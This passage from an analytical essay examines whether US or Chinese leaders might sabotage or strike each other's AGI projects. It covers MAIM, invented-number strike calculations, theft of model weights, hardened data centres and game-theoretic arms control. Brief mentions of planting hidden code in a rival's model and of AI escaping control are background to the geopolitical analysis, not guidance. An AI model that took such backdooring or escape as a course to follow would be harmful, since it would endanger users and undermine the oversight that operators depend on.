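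Patell and Guest therefore propose combining several measures. The government could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI developers train their systems to follow. It could also limit the secrecy of programmes for AI-designed weapons, appoint officials with a record of restraint and give Congress more control over the decision to attack. They think each measure would probably be inadequate alone, and some could backfire. For example, a rival might infer from new rules on AI-designed weapons that such weapons were on the way.

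Patell and Guest's more speculative proposals would put something valuable at stake. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. Engineers could also build weapons that fire only after an enemy attack, or systems that automatically shut down important military data centres if the United States struck first. All of this would require inspections that rivals trusted and sensors that neither side could fool. Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to accept such limits today.

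They are more hopeful about a rival who is merely unsure. He only has to believe that trampling is unlikely enough for waiting to be better than war. The arithmetic above supports them. When a leader doubts several of the necessary beliefs, a small increase in one doubt can be enough to make waiting the better choice.

Current diplomacy is much more modest. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later said the dialogue should help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that each side would alert the other to serious incidents through a direct channel (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also said Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen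 that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). According to the Chinese account of the meeting, Xi called for cooperation on AI safety risks and human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

An alert channel could keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not restrain a government that has gained a decisive advantage. Human control would not guarantee restraint either, because a president could personally approve every step taken to overpower a rival.

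Another weakness of promises to respect sovereignty is that they protect the state, while a ruler may be more worried about his regime. The United States could leave China's borders and independence alone and still welcome the end of Communist Party rule, and party officials could see American AI systems that spread liberal ideas as an attempt to bring it about. The effect of assurances also depends greatly on the leader who receives them. Gorbachev, who already hoped for friendlier relations with the West, believed American assurances much like those that Saddam dismissed.

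### Presidents with a safe retirement

Most elected leaders lack the personal motive for such a war, since few leaders are punished after losing office by regular means, such as an election. A president who lost an election because a rival state had overtaken his country, or even because that state had used AGI to turn voters against him, would probably keep his freedom. Starting a disastrous war could endanger both his country and his own safe retirement.

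Leaders who can retire safely also find it easier to make concessions, as in Debs and Goemans's model. An American president could accept inspections of AI projects or a shared lead with some political damage, whereas a dictator might fear that the same concession would encourage a coup. The president's flexibility only helps if the other side can accept the deal too, and an autocrat might refuse inspectors who could learn how his government controls its people.

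But a secure leader may attack because he fears for the state. Bethmann Hollweg was in no danger of prison when he accepted the risk of a European war in July 1914. Some American officials wanted a preventive war against the Soviet Union after 1945, although they could all expect a quiet retirement. In 2025 the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities, and the administration held that it did not need approval from Congress. The president was not facing forcible removal, and he was attacking a much weaker country that had no nuclear weapons.

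An elected leader might even attack from a position of strength. Mueller points out that a state with AGI could be tempted to stop others from developing it. Such an attack would resemble American proposals for preventive war in the late 1940s more than a gamble to stay in power, and a president who ordered it could be popular and safe in office.

Not all elected leaders expect to retire safely. Argentina's officers feared trials after a peaceful handover of power, and an elected president could have the same fear. Some autocrats, meanwhile, have powerful colleagues who can restrain them, which in Weeks's account makes them more careful about war. China is hard to classify because a large party governs it, but Xi has removed the presidential term limit and gathered a great deal of power himself. His colleagues might share his fear and support a war if a rival's AGI threatened the whole party,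 but they might find it easier to replace him if it threatened only him.

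## Whether a threatened leader would attack a rival's AGI project

A leader who feared a rival's AGI project could try to catch up with it, steal from it, sabotage it or bomb it. He could also start a war elsewhere or try to negotiate a deal. Analysts disagree most about sabotage and bombing. Some expect governments to attack any project that threatens them, while others think an attack would be too dangerous or achieve too little to be worth trying.

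### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known prediction of an attack comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. They write about superintelligence, a step beyond AGI, which is AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that if a state was about to build superintelligence alone, its rivals would fear for their survival, because the state might use the system to overpower them or might lose control of it, which would threaten everyone. Either danger would lead the rivals to disable the project, by means ranging from secretly spoiling its training runs to destroying its data centres.

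Hendrycks and his co-authors call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear powers. They argue that no state would race to superintelligence alone, because it would expect its rivals to wreck the attempt. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, disputes the comparison. During the Cold War, neither side could safely strike first because the other could still have retaliated, but MAIM requires each side to be ready to strike first. Each would have to watch the other's research constantly and decide from incomplete evidence when it had become dangerous.

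In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims and estimates the probability of each. He gives a 70% chance that China expects it would lose nearly all its power if the United States built superintelligence alone. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it attacks American AI development and delays it by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60% chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that MAIM operates as its proponents describe.

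More worryingly, the same odds imply a 42% chance that China attacks with some success, and about a 17% chance (0.42 × 0.4) that it does so and the United States refuses to back down. Delaney does not spell out this implication. The odds are one analyst's judgements, and nobody has the data to estimate them.

Delaney thinks Chinese spies would probably notice if AI began to speed up American AI research, since the process would take months or years. But influential people in China are more likely than Americans to doubt that current methods lead to superintelligence, so China might see the progress and misjudge what it meant. The United States could also add chips and lengthen its training runs so gradually that no single step would provoke China to attack. Delaney answers that a vague threat can still deter. Russia, for example, doesn't know exactly what would make NATO shoot down one of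 its aircraft, but it is more careful than it would be if it knew NATO never would.

Delaney counts China as having lost its power if either the Communist Party falls or the country stops being a great power. Party leaders might react very differently to these two outcomes. They would be disappointed by a weaker China that the party still ruled, but perhaps not enough to go to war with the United States over it.

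MAIM assumes a moment of danger that Mazarr, who works at RAND, thinks will probably never come. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others. Like Fearon, he also expects a long delay before most of its benefits appear. He admits that leaders who believed in a sudden breakthrough might act on that belief even if it was false, but so far he sees little sign that American or Chinese officials think this way.

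### What would make an attack more likely

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask when a government would be tempted to use force. The newsletter Import AI lists the four variables in their revised version: the expected shift in the balance of power, how well a preventive attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. An attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last.

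The fourth variable matters because a leader who expects war in any case is choosing only when to fight. The Austro-Hungarian diplomat Andrian-Werburg reasoned this way in 1914.

Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. One plausible reason is that a state that already had AGI would have better tools for attacking and less to fear from retaliation than a state trying to stop a rival from building it. But the United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs for four years and did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from building one, so even a strong position doesn't make such an attack likely.

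The finding about war is also weak evidence about sabotage. A government that would never risk a war over AGI might still approve a cyberattack if it thought nobody would trace it.

Some evidence suggests that beliefs about AGI affect how aggressively people want to respond. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND crisis exercises about a sudden AGI breakthrough. Participants who thought AGI would give the first state to build it a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive American response, which would have required the government to bypass usual procedures meant partly to stop hasty decisions. Exercises are weak evidence about a real crisis, since participants don't have to live with the consequences. But these exercises suggest that officials with the same information could recommend very different actions because they disagree about what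 AGI is.

### Racing, theft and sabotage

Catching up is the safest response for a state that can manage it. If the two sides stay close, neither gains a decisive advantage and the main reason to attack disappears. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage an American project, because Russia has no other way to compete.

Theft could help a state stay close even if its own research lagged. Training an AI model produces a large file of numbers called weights, and a spy who copied the file would have the finished model. Delaney thinks China might still be able to steal weights when AI was already speeding up American research. China might fall behind anyway, because it has fewer chips to run the stolen model on. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes's report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States prepare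 to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China builds it first.

Spying can also calm a government by showing it that a rival has made less progress than it feared. Delaney therefore concludes that someone who prefers MAIM to an unrestrained race should want AI developers to stop short of the strongest security, so that rivals can see what they are doing and can use a cyberattack instead of a missile to interfere. But weaker security would also help criminals and terrorists steal the developers' models.

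In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller mentions chip factories, power lines, the models themselves, and the researchers and investors behind them as possible targets of sabotage. Delaney ranks possible Chinese attacks from least to most severe: cyberattacks; untraceable sabotage, such as hiring American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables; killing leading researchers; missile strikes; and nuclear weapons. He thinks each step is much less likely than the one before. China might also plant hidden code in an American model, or merely claim that it had, which could make the United States afraid to use the model for anything military.

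Delaney hopes that small attacks would show the United States what China would not tolerate and leave time to negotiate. For this to work, the Americans would have to know who had attacked them and why. China would risk retaliation by admitting that it had made a training run fail, but if it hid its part, the company might blame a software fault and start again.

Secrecy also weakens deterrence. Mueller points out that a government cannot easily threaten to punish an attack if it may never learn who carried it out. This probably makes sabotage the most tempting kind of attack, though a series of small attacks could still lead to a war that neither side planned.

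### Bombing data centres, or fighting over Taiwan

A missile strike on a data centre would be obvious. Stokes discussed such strikes in the CNAS report, and several news outlets treated this as a call to bomb China. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him calling strikes the final option, which "would be the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk." He thought cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

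Stokes's report advises the government to hold a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* reports that he said at an online event that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should examine such scenarios. Asking officials to prepare for that decision is a serious proposal, but it is milder than the headlines and falls short of recommending a strike.

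It is somewhat at odds with the rest of the report, which argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance. A state would first have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and Stokes thinks states would sometimes fail to do so. If so, a strike could start a war over an advantage that never appeared. An exercise might help officials discover this, provided they were willing to conclude that they should not intervene.

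The report also drew criticism in Beijing. *Military strikes on China's data centers*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called such talk indistinguishable from terrorism. It stressed the think tank's ties to the American government and suggested that these ideas could become official policy. State media have an interest in making American analysts look dangerous, so the article does not show what Chinese leaders thought. But those leaders may well take a rehearsal for bombing China more seriously than intended, and respond by protecting their project or preparing an attack of their own.

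Analysts disagree about whether strikes would work. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Delaney replies to similar objections that advanced chips are currently concentrated in relatively few places, which makes them fairly easy to destroy. Both could be right, since an attacker might cripple this year's largest training run while leaving most of the industry intact. The developers could then rebuild underground or divide the work among many smaller sites, although Delaney thinks this would be slow and expensive.

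TechRadar mentions in passing that Iranian missiles hit some Amazon Web Services data centres in wartime and knocked American military capabilities offline. This is thin evidence, but it supports Stokes's point that conventional weapons can put a data centre out of action. It is much weaker evidence that they could stop an AGI project, because the attacker would also have to prevent the developers from moving their work to other sites, and Iran was not attacking the homeland of a nuclear power with a large reserve of computers.

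China could do far more damage by detonating a nuclear weapon high above the United States. The electromagnetic pulse would damage the power grid and electronics across much of the country, and Delaney estimates that it could set AI development back by years. But it would also disrupt hospitals, water supplies and the armed forces, so an American president could hardly treat it as a limited attack on a few companies.

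A Chinese leader might attack Taiwan instead of the American project itself. Taiwan's factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a war there could cut off the project's future supply, though it would not affect the chips already installed in American data centres. An attack could therefore slow a project that was still years from AGI, but would hardly affect one that was a few months away, when Chinese leaders would have most reason to be afraid. China would also lose access to the factories, and it could end up at war with the United States.

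Leaders are more likely to attack a rival's AI project during a war that began for other reasons than to start a war over it. Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan, either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or to force concessions. Delaney thinks strikes on American soil would seem less outlandish once such a war was under way. Even leaders who would never start a war over AI might then use the war to decide who leads in AI.

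### When a strike would pay

Invented numbers show how frightened a regime would have to be before bombing a rival's project made sense. Suppose that a strike has a 0.2 chance of causing a major war, which the regime would survive with probability 0.1. If no major war follows, the strike stops the project with probability 0.4, and the regime then has a 0.95 chance of surviving. If the strike fails without causing a major war, the regime is in exactly the same danger as before. Let *r* be its risk of falling if it does not strike. Its chance of surviving after a strike is

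0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × [0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × (1 − *r*)] = 0.324 + 0.48(1 − *r*).

Waiting gives it a chance of 1 − *r*. Striking is better if

0.324 > 0.52(1 − *r*),

which means that *r* must be above about 38%. A regime that puts its risk at 50% raises its chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.56 by striking. One that puts its risk at 25% lowers its chance from 0.75 to 0.68.

This regime does not have to be desperate to attack. At the threshold it still has a 62% chance of surviving in peace, and the strike has only a 32% overall chance of stopping the project. It can accept such poor odds because the most likely result, a failed strike without a major war, leaves it no worse off. Failure was worse for leaders in the simple gamble described earlier, because defeat left them with a 10% chance of keeping power.

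The threshold moves a great deal if the assumptions change.

| Assumption changed | Strike pays if the risk of falling without it is above |
|---|---|
| None | 38% |
| Chance of major war is 0.4 instead of 0.2 | 58% |
| Regime has no chance of surviving a major war, instead of 0.1 | 42% |
| Regime has a 0.5 chance of surviving a major war | 22% |
| Strike stops the project with probability 0.2 instead of 0.4 | 52% |
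| A successful strike only delays the project, leaving a 0.7 chance of survival instead of 0.95 | 53% |
| A failed strike halves the regime's chance of survival | 57% |
| Covert sabotage with a 0.05 chance of major war and a 0.2 chance of stopping the project | 23% |

The threat of nuclear retaliation deters this regime mainly by making a strike more likely to lead to a major war. Making that war more destructive adds little deterrence, because the regime already expected to perish in it. This is a limited form of truncated punishment.

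The attacker's own nuclear weapons have the opposite effect, as in Putin's case. If they give him an even chance of surviving a major war, the threshold falls to 22%. Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, worries that if a government thinks a rival is about to make its nuclear weapons useless, it might feel it has to strike while they still work.

Doubt about whether a strike would succeed raises the threshold, while doubt about the danger itself lowers the regime's estimate of *r*. In the earlier calculation, *r* was the product of the chances that a decisive advantage is possible, that the rival would get it first and that the rival would use it to destroy the regime. A leader who faced no other danger and gave all three the same probability would have to put each above about 72% before a strike was worthwhile. Many leaders who took AGI seriously would give probabilities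 well below that.

A leader would need much less fear of losing power to try covert sabotage, even though it is only half as likely to work in this example. If sabotage carried no risk of war, and failure still did the leader no harm, it would be worth trying once the regime's risk was above 5%, however small its chance of success. Mueller similarly argues that a defence that makes an attack unlikely to succeed may not deter it if the attacker loses little by trying again.

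The calculation leaves out the leader's other choices. Suppose he puts his risk at 50%, and a strike would give him a 56% chance of surviving. If he could reduce the risk to 40% by stealing the rival's research, theft would give him a 60% chance and be the better choice. A strike is his best option only if the danger is high and these safer responses have failed or come too late.

### Making the project harder to attack

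The state with the leading project could respond to these incentives by protecting that project. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient to attacks and prepare defences against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. They think the government should first make sure it can survive the transition to AGI, however fast it goes, because an all-out race could cause a war. Their strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it down.

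Mazarr favours a similar approach, in which data centres are dispersed, hidden or physically reinforced and society can keep working after an attack. Like Frelinger and Mueller, he draws on the Cold War, when submarines and protected missiles meant that neither side had to fire first for fear of losing its weapons. A government that knows it can withstand an attack has less reason to panic over ambiguous intelligence.

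In the strike calculation, protection that halves the chance of stopping the project raises the threshold for attacking from 38% to 52%, so it could prevent some attacks. Mueller notes that the owner has to pay most of the cost in advance, and that a determined enemy can look for whichever weak point remains. Stronger security would also slow the research, which a company that thought it was in a race would find hard to accept.

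Protecting an AGI project from attack may also frighten a rival. If Chinese leaders saw the United States moving its data centres underground, they could conclude that they would soon be unable to stop its AGI project. They would then have a deadline, as the German generals thought they had in 1914, and might attack before the work was finished. The United States could reduce this danger by protecting its projects early, while AGI still seemed distant and nobody was close to deciding to strike.

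Mueller's category of defensive measures even includes destroying an enemy's ability to attack before the enemy can use it. That would itself be a preventive attack, with the same risk of causing a major war.

### Promises and talks

Reassurance would reduce the fear itself. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each show restraint in using new AI capabilities. He does not expect promises to be enough, because the two governments trust each other too little, but he thinks further measures could build on them.

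Even a modest assurance could prevent a strike, especially if an attack would end it. Suppose again that a regime puts its risk at 50% and would gain from a strike. If the rival's assurance holds whether or not the regime attacks, it must bring the risk below 38%. If the assurance lapses after an attack, a failed strike returns the regime to its original 50% risk. Striking is then still worth 0.56, so the assurance only has to bring the risk below 44%. The offer of exile discussed earlier works the same way.

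Assurances of this kind would do little to ease the second fear in MAIM, that the rival will lose control of its system. A Chinese leader could fully believe that the American president meant him no harm and still want to stop a project he thought was unsafe. He would need evidence about how the system worked and who could shut it down.

A threatened leader might also prefer that both sides slow down. Delaney expects that if China were worried enough to sabotage American AI, it would be willing to limit its own if the United States did the same. An American president could accept a joint slowdown more easily than slowing down alone. Both countries would need inspections they trusted, since each would otherwise suspect the other of continuing in secret.

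*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to explain why such a deal is difficult. Root's first model is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries do best economically if they cooperate but each has reason to sabotage the other. To use invented payoffs, suppose each country gets 5 if both cooperate and 2 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 6 and its victim gets 0. Whatever the other does, each country is better off sabotaging, since 6 is more than 5 and 2 is more than 0, so both end up with 2.

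Root finds that powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of a first strike each make the rivalry worse. The effect of repeated rounds is surprising, because in many prisoner's dilemmas repetition helps people cooperate by letting them punish cheating later. An AGI race may offer less opportunity to punish cheating if one breakthrough could end the race.

Cooperation becomes possible in Root's model when he adds dangers that both countries share, such as AI that escapes control or spreads to terrorists. In the example, suppose that any sabotage lowers both countries' payoffs by another 2, because each then cuts corners on safety. A country that sabotages a cooperative rival now gets 4, which is less than the 5 it would get by cooperating. But if it expects the rival to sabotage, it should still sabotage too, since it would get 0 instead of the −2 it would get by cooperating.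 The shared danger therefore makes a deal worth keeping only if each country believes that the other will keep it.

Checking this would be hard. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe argue that ordinary arms control suits AI badly because military and civilian systems are often nearly identical. An inspector who could tell them apart would also learn a great deal about a country's military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies instead form an "AI cartel" whose members would make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example with separate hardware or watermarks that inspectors could verify. Companies that joined would gain access to valuable markets.

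The proposal could help governments watch each other's weapons without inspecting every business that uses AI. It seems less useful for stopping a threatened leader from attacking a rival's AGI project. A general-purpose AGI might do military work even if no one built it for that, so a label on military systems would not reassure a leader who feared the civilian system itself.

American and Chinese officials are still far from either kind of agreement. CNAS reports that Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Nothing officials have publicly described since then, from the September dialogue to the Shenzhen summit, includes a promise to leave each other's AI projects alone or inspections that would show how close each side is to AGI.
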